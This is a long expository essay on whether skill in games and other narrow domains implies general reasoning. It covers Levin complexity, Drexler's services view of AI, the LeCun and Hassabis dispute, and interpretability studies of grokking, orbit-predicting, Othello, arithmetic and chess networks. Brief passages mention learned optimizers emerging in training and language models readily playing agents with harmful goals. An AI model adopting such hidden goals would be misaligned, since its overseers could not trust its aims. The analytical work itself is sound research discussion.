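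The same kind of short program plays perfect Go. It consists of the rules (including a ban on repeating positions, so that games end) and minimax. Suppose it is a page of code, about 2,000 characters or 16,000 bits. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has 47 million parameters, which take up 1.5 billion bits at 32 bits each. That figure overstates how much the network has learned, but it is more than 90,000 times the length of the program, and the network still doesn't play perfectly.

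However, nobody can run it. Even a program that never examined a position twice would have to examine up to 2 × 10^170 positions. At a billion billion positions per second, this would take 2 × 10^152 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Unlike the stone game, Go has no known exact shortcut.

So a useful measure of simplicity has to take computing time into account. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

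Levin complexity = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log2 of running time), over all programs that produce the output.

The logarithm comes from a way of searching for programs that runs all of them side by side, giving each program of l bits a share of 2^−l of the machine's time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after roughly t × 2^l steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is l + log2 t. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore increases this sum as much as doubling its running time.

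Minimax still easily beats the network on this measure. The logarithm of 2 × 10^170 is only about 566, and allowing a thousand steps for each position adds ten more, so the total comes to about 16,600 bits. The network's total remains near 1.5 billion unless somebody can compress its parameters enormously. Levin's measure is right to count both length and time, but it penalizes time far too mildly to describe the training of a game-playing network. An AlphaZero network does the same fixed amount of arithmetic for every position, so it can't use a method that needs more, however short that method is, and training has to find a longer, faster one.

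*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that an observer with limited computing power can find more structure in data than the process that generated it contains. The multiple-of-three rule, for example, appears nowhere in the rules of the stone game. By the standard theories of information, AlphaZero seems to have learned next to nothing, because a short program containing the rules already determines everything about the game. The paper calls this conclusion "clearly missing the mark". It proposes a measure of how much such structure a model stores in its parameters, and suggests that the stored structure can help with a new task if both tasks can use the same learned circuits.

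Neither the minimax program nor its fast substitute contains any knowledge of other domains. The minimax half of the program would work for chess if someone replaced the rules, so that half is general across games. The fast substitute probably loses much of this generality, because knowing which groups of stones will survive does not help in chess. If so, the time limit makes the player narrower, rather than the pressure to be short. Defenders of the compression argument could reply that systems with more time to compute before they answer could make more use of slow, general procedures. But the rules of the new domain would still have to come from a person or from data.

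### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built an account of advanced AI on the separation between skill and generality. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. The two abilities go together so closely in humans that people use one word for both. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still produce brilliant solutions and would still seem intelligent.

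AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, so a capable system does not have to keep changing itself. Rewards shape AlphaZero's network during training but play no part afterwards, and a developer can release the trained network as fixed software. AI systems can also learn from the pooled experience of many copies and pass on a skill by download.

Drexler therefore locates general intelligence in the process of developing AI. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to acquire new capabilities without limit, and a collection of AI services could have it if one of those services was creating new ones. Developing AI involves tasks such as designing training algorithms, searching for architectures, designing chips and testing products, and Drexler argues that none of them requires universal competence. He calls agents "a class of service-providing products", and some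 services need them. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he gave the example of self-driving cars, which have to plan and act in the world.

His example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent is a translator. It would translate better if it knew history, chemistry and human psychology, and one could improve it until it knew practically everything, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. AlphaZero shows that a system can have great skill without breadth. The translator is a counterexample to a different step in the argument, because it would have great breadth and still no goals of its own, at least if training didn't give it any.

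Drexler accepts that agents can be dangerous, that people could combine services into a powerful agent, and that evolutionary pressures could produce one from less capable parts. But he argues that nothing about general capability makes either outcome inevitable. Services that have goals can have limited ones, such as completing a task in a given time with given resources, and a group of services that propose plans and criticize each other's plans need not behave like one agent with one aim. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that using many narrowly trained services might also be a way to avoid learned optimizers, since varied tasks seem to encourage them.

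The weak point in Drexler's argument is the service that creates other services. Creating a service for a new problem means working out what the problem requires, dividing it up and noticing when the pieces don't fit, which looks a lot like cross-domain reasoning. Drexler is right if a pool of narrow tools can do this collectively, but not if one component has to do most of it, because that component would be the general system he hoped to do without.

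### The reply from foundation models

The foundation models of the next few years were evidence against part of this picture. These are networks that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Suppose it costs 100 units to train a system from scratch for one task, while a shared model costs 1,000 units plus 1 unit for each task. Separate training is cheaper for up to ten tasks, but for a thousand tasks it costs 100,000 units, compared with 2,000 for the shared model.

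At the 2018 talk, an audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than one with either alone. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, and asked what reward function would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Predicting the next word turned out to be a workable objective for chemistry and Greek, though not for tennis. That kind of training produced the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, which can handle a broad range of subjects.

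In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but that language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that packing so many functions into one system would only hide their complexity, and he conceded that language models had weakened this argument significantly, if not decisively. He still thought the services picture fitted AI development well, because developers adapt general models to focused roles. He thought language models had even shown that intelligence could emerge without goals, but he did not find this reassuring, because the same models can readily play the part of an agent with goals, including very bad ones.

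None of this shows that mastering any vast domain requires general reasoning. Foundation models became broad by training on broad data, as one would expect if breadth of training is what matters. They test Wentworth's claim about varied tasks much better than AlphaZero does, but imperfectly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimizers, so a system that learns to predict people may learn to reason about optimization and then reuse that machinery for its own outputs. This could happen in a language model, which learns from text that humans wrote, but not in AlphaZero, which learned from its own games. If researchers find general-purpose search in a language model, they will have to work out whether it came from training on varied tasks or from learning to imitate people.

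### Whether anything is general

Others accept that today's systems are broad but deny that breadth is the right goal. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was about to leave Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that they are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he considers brains and foundation models to be approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that humans had managed to invent chess. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence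 "complete BS"* quotes the exchange.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, with finite time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is also true of every computer. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2^40 cases, or about 1.1 trillion. Most such rules have no pattern, so just writing one down takes about 137 gigabytes. No brain or computer will ever master more than a vanishing fraction of them, and there would be no point in trying. By this standard a person is no more general than a calculator, so the standard is not much help in comparing the two.

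Their practical argument is better. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. A system that concentrates on one task avoids this, so they expect an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist like AlphaFold. They allow one exception for systems that specialize internally, for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. That exception weakens the argument considerably, because some large language models already work this way. Negative transfer may therefore be a reason to build broad systems out of specialized parts, but it doesn't suggest that one system can't be both broad and excellent.

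In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure success by how quickly it acquires new skills. Such a system is an extremely general learner that produces specialists, so it is close to Drexler's service of creating services, and even to what Hassabis means by "general". Much of the dispute is about whether "general" describes what a finished system can do or what an architecture could learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with Hassabis on a factual question, how wide a range of tasks humans can learn under realistic limits, but no one has measured that, and AlphaZero is consistent with either view.

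### Strange intelligence

The two sides were closer in their views of current systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Hassabis described current AI as "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that LeCun also denied that language models were a path to it. The scholars discussed in Daily Nous thought that much the same sort of systems had already reached that level or were close to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer an explanation of why such disputes are hard to settle. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are so many kinds of goal and environment that nobody can combine them into one score without making arbitrary choices.

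Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how the tasks are weighted. If system A scores 90 on one task and 30 on another, while system B scores 50 and 60, A leads by 60 to 55 when both tasks count equally. If the second task counts double, B leads by about 57 to 50. With thousands of tasks, the choice of weights can determine nearly the whole ranking. This is a problem for Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is all or nothing, although he could answer that a shared mechanism might exist even if no test score measures it properly.

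Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than ordinary people at others, without ever matching the human pattern of abilities. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which have at least one superhuman ability alongside serious deficits. Success in one kind of task is therefore poor evidence of ability in others. In humans, a high IQ score may go along with a wider set of abilities. Language models can score above the human average, but there is no reason to assume that the correlation found in humans holds for machines. Chollet made the same argument about chess.

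Failures are just as hard to interpret. Researchers can make an image-recognition network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Later experiments found that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans don't perceive, although some critics had taken the errors as proof that the networks had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a Go program that falls for a trick any amateur would spot may still be superhuman in most positions. Its mistake is evidence about which regularities it uses to play Go, but doesn't help us decide whether it could reason about anything else.

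## The case that networks collect special-case rules, tested on small models

If a network is only a large collection of special-case rules, as some researchers suspect, people overstate how general it is even within its own domain. It would handle a new position because several of its old heuristics happen to apply there at once.

Many weak rules together can produce high accuracy. Suppose 101 rules each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right about 98 percent of the time. Real heuristics overlap, so the gain is smaller, and many of them may fail together on unusual cases. We therefore can't tell from a high score on typical cases whether a network has learned one general rule or combines many weak ones. Nobody knows an exact rule for good play in Go, so researchers have studied this question on small problems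 whose exact rule they know.

### A network that learned the rule

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 = 130 wraps round to 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113). The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking".

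When they took the network apart, Nanda and colleagues found that it turns addition into rotation:

1. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a clock hand after a steps. It does the same for b.
2. It combines the two rotations with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. The wrap-around comes free, because a hand that takes 130 steps on this clock stops where it would after 17.
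3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. It repeats this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

One frequency would barely be enough. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 for 60 + 70, almost as much as the right answer. The other frequencies separate them. Here are the scores if all five count equally, which is close to what the network does:

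| k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything except those five improved it slightly. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

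They also tracked the mechanism through training. The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method developed, but the network's answers on unseen pairs stayed bad. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that interference from the memorized answers was masking the general method. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never grokked.

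In this network, small parameters and short descriptions went together, which bears on Vendrov's objection that they are different things. The full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits (12,769 answers at 6.8 bits each), whereas naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes 22 bits. The rotation method also needed smaller parameters than memorizing the answers did. One example doesn't prove a general link, but defenders of compactness would expect this result.

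The resulting algorithm is fully general within its domain. It works for the whole table, including the 70 percent of pairs that the network never saw, but it is useless for anything else. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes the approach as elegant but specific to modular addition. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo 113 has the same circular structure if zero is excluded. A network would still have to learn a new arrangement of the numbers around the circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a quite different system, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

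Modular addition may be a task that favors learning a general rule, though. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of mechanism matter in this task, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. If so, the network could either learn the rule or memorize a table of answers, and no collection of decent heuristics was available as an alternative.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

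Planetary motion has more room for partial solutions. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which predicts them very well. Newton explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. His law covers far more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

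To find out what lay behind the predictions, they built a test called an inductive bias probe, which looks at how a network extrapolates from very little data. The experimenter first decides what the "state" of the world is, which for an orbit means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The experimenter then makes up many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state, and trains a separate copy of the network briefly on each. If the network relies on the state, each copy should give nearly the same answer for two inputs with nearly the same state. The experimenter compares the results with those of an "oracle" that receives the state directly.

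With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in almost the same state. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times. The researchers concluded that the network had pieced together heuristics that change with the slice of data.

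In the force test, no network could work out a planet's mass from its path, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two force values from each test orbit, so that only the distance was left to vary, but the formulas still came out wrong. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help either.

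It is less clear that the network holds five different laws. All five formulas describe one network's predictions. If those predictions are poor, the search may well return a new odd formula for each sample even though the network computes a single messy function. The oracle shows that the search works on good predictions, but it doesn't test whether the search is stable on poor ones. The probe is better evidence, but it can only show that a network doesn't use the state the experimenter had in mind.

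### What it took to get Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the failure on how the network received its data and how much past data it could use. They made three changes.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Before training, nothing marks bin 3,000 as a neighbour of bin 3,001, and after 20 billion tokens of training data the network had only partly learned how the bins were arranged. Liu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a known quantity. The coordinates they recovered had an R² of just 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. A network can hardly compute distances from such imprecise coordinates, so they switched to continuous ones.

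That created a new problem, because small errors in continuous predictions build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Their second change added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

With both changes and a window of 100 past positions, the network modelled the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did. Probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions from the network almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). The third change cut the window to two positions, and the probes then recovered the force almost exactly (0.999) but the ellipse's dimensions only roughly (about 0.9).

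The reason for choosing two is that Newton's law fixes acceleration. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions has little left to work out apart from that pull.

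So the network did learn something Newtonian, but with a good deal of help. The sun also had the same mass in every orbit that Liu and colleagues simulated, whereas in the earlier study it varied by a factor of ten. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not its sun's mass, so a window of two positions wouldn't be enough for the earlier study's data. The evidence that the network learned Newtonian mechanics is that probes found force represented inside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a network doesn't provide an explicit law, and that their probes work only if the researcher already knows what to look for.

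The Keplerian result may matter more for the present dispute. Fitting an ellipse is a compact rule that covers every orbit in the domain, so a network without Newton's law doesn't necessarily have a bag of heuristics. It may have a different general method. The Keplerian networks predicted better over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training rewards prediction, so here it gave no advantage to Newton's law, which also applies to tides and cannonballs. This is a problem for the argument from compression to general reasoning, because training in one domain may select a rule that works throughout that domain but isn't useful outside it, even when a more widely useful rule would also work.

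### Local rules in an Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a much-studied transformer with 25 million parameters. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

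The network nonetheless seems to keep track of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read the board from the network's internal values and then edit it, after which the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Their first probes were complicated enough that they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Later work found that a simple linear probe can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

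The list of moves shows which squares are filled, so part of the board can be guessed without working out any changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with this kind of guess and found that the evidence for an internal board holds up best when squares are labelled "mine" and "yours". In the same tests, the network chose a legal move in 99.94 percent of 58,992 positions. The rate fell to 98.67 percent just after a player had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't show.

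Finding a representation of the board inside the network doesn't show whether the network computes it with a general rule. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* traced some of the calculation to single neurons. One of them applies a rule about four neighbouring squares in a row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it misfires when the discs on B4 or C4 have the wrong colour, though later layers usually correct the error. Deeper in the network, 610 neurons each detect, almost without error, patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers called their report interim and did not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside these rules.

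Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on Othello too. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained copies of a network on 100 labelled games, and checked whether different orders of moves that lead to the same board received the same label. Their transformer chose legal moves 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored 0.703 on this consistency test, no better than a transformer with no Othello training (0.708). It was also worse at telling different boards apart, especially boards with the same legal moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, some of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the right moves.

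The network had still learned something about the board. On a new task, judging which colour had more discs, the same transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time after its Othello training and 75.4 percent without it. It appears to keep about as much information about the board as it needs to produce legal moves, which is all it was trained to do.

Local rules count against in-domain generality only if they leave some cases uncovered. Only 1,036 patterns of discs make a move legal in Othello. A network with a perfect detector for each pattern, and a correct board to apply them to, would identify the legal moves in every position. It would be a general algorithm, even though it had separate rules for each square. Othello-GPT's remaining errors suggest that it falls slightly short of this, while a short program that followed the rules of the game would make no errors.

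However, a short program may not fit inside the network. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and it can't feed a finished board from one move into the start of its calculation for the next. Readers of the 2024 report argued that a large set of local rules might be close to the best solution for this architecture.

### Sums in language models

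Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the general method taught in school, even though language models have read many explanations of that method. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the answers for a given operation, and the researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to a simple pattern. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Together, many small increases give 158 the highest score.

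Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on sums matching that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of about 95%. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular sum did much more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. In the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer weaker support.

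Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of Llama3-8B, and did find an algorithm. In their account, the models place each number on a helix that combines a straight line with circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. When a model adds 47 and 38, the ten-step circle turns by 7 and then by 8, giving a final digit of 5, while the hundred-step circle and the line put the answer near 85. This is much like the rotation in the modular addition network. Removing the helix from a model's internal values harmed its addition about as much as removing everything it had stored about the number.

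The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest, and may describe some of the same machinery at different scales. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds to even numbers as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as a wave that repeats every two steps. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of a larger mixture, and the accuracy figures give them some support. GPT-J, one of the models, correctly answered 80.5 percent of sums of two numbers below 100, so if it has a general method, it carries it out imprecisely. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats the question as open.

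These experiments cover sums that a model answers in one step. A model that writes out its working can follow the schoolbook procedure digit by digit, however its neurons compute each step.

### Why some networks end up with a rule

Part of the explanation is how much of the domain the training data covers. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on more of the table, the long delay disappeared, and errors on seen and unseen pairs fell together. Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in a simple test with oscillating motion. The share of the spatial map that a network failed to capture was roughly 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. With twice as many bins, a network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. At larger scales, extra data helped less.

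Testing a network early in training can miss a general algorithm, but longer training does not always produce one. After 5,000 passes, the modular addition network would have looked like a lookup table in tests, although the general method was already forming inside it. Readers of the Othello report wondered whether longer training would likewise replace the local rules with something neater. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such replacement in the language model Pythia-6.9B, whose heuristics they followed from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics became more settled, and the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism earlier or later in training. The modular addition network may have been special because it had fitted its training data completely, so weight decay could then remove whatever was wasteful, whereas a language model never finishes fitting its text.

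Architecture limits which rules a network can use. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single symbol, so it can't add column by column without first recovering the digits. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game move by move. The orbit network learned Newton's force once its input covered too little of the past for it to fit an ellipse easily.

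Researchers can also build part of the answer into the network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* proposes restricting the modular addition network so that it can do little except rotate, which should make it skip memorization. This is a sensible way to get a network to learn a rule that somebody already knows. But each such assumption makes the result weaker evidence that pressure to compress is enough on its own to produce general rules.

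A Go network has a fixed number of layers and no known short formula to learn, so it is closer to Othello-GPT than to the modular adder. A large set of overlapping local rules is therefore the more likely solution, and such rules would help explain why some superhuman Go programs have blind spots that amateurs can exploit.

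## What Go and chess networks have learned

In a program such as AlphaZero, the network learned what it does but people wrote the tree search, so only the network is evidence about what training produces. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network's move probabilities and its estimate of the result to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves with the best scores until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
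2. It adds that position and runs the network on it.
3. It updates the average value of every position it passed through on the way.
4. After a set number of these visits, the program plays the move it visited most.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the score that a search of this kind uses in step 1:

average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

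Here p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that went through this move, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.60. Move B has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.1 and 9 visits, so it scores 0.65. The search visits B next, although the network gave it a much lower probability.

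In training, the network learns to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, explains that a better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

### How much of the planning people programmed

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Each played with its search and without it. These are the ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 percent:

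| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimate only | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raises AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points over playing from its move probabilities alone, so the full program should score about 98 percent against the network playing that way. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the move probabilities alone solved 56.1 percent and the full program solved 95.6 percent. The value-estimate results in the middle column presumably include one step of look-ahead, since the program can only use a value estimate to choose a move by comparing the positions that the legal moves lead to.

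The pattern is similar in Go. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

Ordinary search code does most of the planning that spectators see in these programs, so calling AlphaZero's network a superhuman planner credits it with the programmers' work. But a network that plays Go at professional level without search has learned a great deal.

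### Strong chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained transformers to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

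Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero did with search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score.

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Many moves scored close to 100 percent, so it could switch between plans without completing any. To finish these games, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once all five scored above 99 percent.

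Among smaller networks of equal size, those with 2 layers solved 55 percent of a set of puzzles and those with 4 layers solved 41 percent, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80 percent. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which would help a network that looks ahead but would also help one that builds complicated heuristics out of simple ones.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate general algorithms. But they measured quality of play, and a large enough set of heuristics might play just as well. Their network also played well below Stockfish's level, and they couldn't say whether a larger one would close the gap.

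*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, gives examples of what a network designed for chess can do in a single pass. In one position, the network traps a white rook by advancing a pawn. If the researchers remove the white pawn on b2, which the trap depends on, the network no longer tries the trap. In another position, it finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. The team chose these examples itself, and they don't show how the network found the moves.

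### Human and other concepts

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that chess players use. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any such concept must have come from its own play. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they used simple probes to find the layers and stage of training at which each concept became readable. The bishop pair (having both bishops) was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers.

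Lisa Schut and colleagues later found concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not already have, and taught them to grandmasters. This suggests that at least some of what the network learned is regular enough for a person to pick up from examples and use in new positions, because unrelated special cases would be much harder to teach.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a Leela network uses such information. They split the network into "features", units that each respond to one kind of pattern on particular squares, and changed the features to see which moves became more or less likely.

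Some features match their descriptions closely. One responds to the opponent's knights, without error in the sample Lin and colleagues checked. Tactical features match less closely. One responds when the opponent's queen threatens mate in one, and this description fits 67 percent of the cases in which the feature is active. But the feature is active in only 10 percent of the cases that fit the description. Lin and colleagues think low figures like this arise because the network's features are more specific than their descriptions. If so, the network has several detectors that each respond to some of these threats, rather than one that responds to all of them, as one would expect from a collection of heuristics.

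The 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves have, on average, about 13 features in common, or 7 percent of the combined set. The network therefore seems to assess moves in parallel, using mostly separate features for each.

*Chessformer* (2026) reports similar features in Maia-3, another chess transformer. Many respond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. Some made no sense to the researchers until they looked at individual squares.

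### Look-ahead inside the network

A network could recognize a fork by its shape without working out the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network does work out later moves. They removed the tree search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words, so the researchers could see which squares mattered at each layer.

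The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

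To test this, they added or removed a piece in each position, or made a similarly small change, which altered the right answer for the strong network but hardly affected the weak one. They ran the network on both versions and copied the internal values for one square from the changed run into the original run. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the values for the most sensitive unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

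Two further results support this. First, one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting that one connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Second, a simple probe predicted the third move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy.

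Jenner and colleagues also found that, of the network's 360 attention heads, 22 link squares a knight's move apart, 27 link squares a bishop's move apart and 29 link squares a rook's move apart. These heads work all over the board, unlike the Othello neuron that applies a rule only to A4 and its neighbours.

Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and they don't claim that it looks ahead everywhere. In 83 percent of these puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature, so some of the mechanism may be specialized for sacrifices. The square of the opponent's reply also mattered less than one would expect if the network calculated step by step, and the researchers were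 unsure why.

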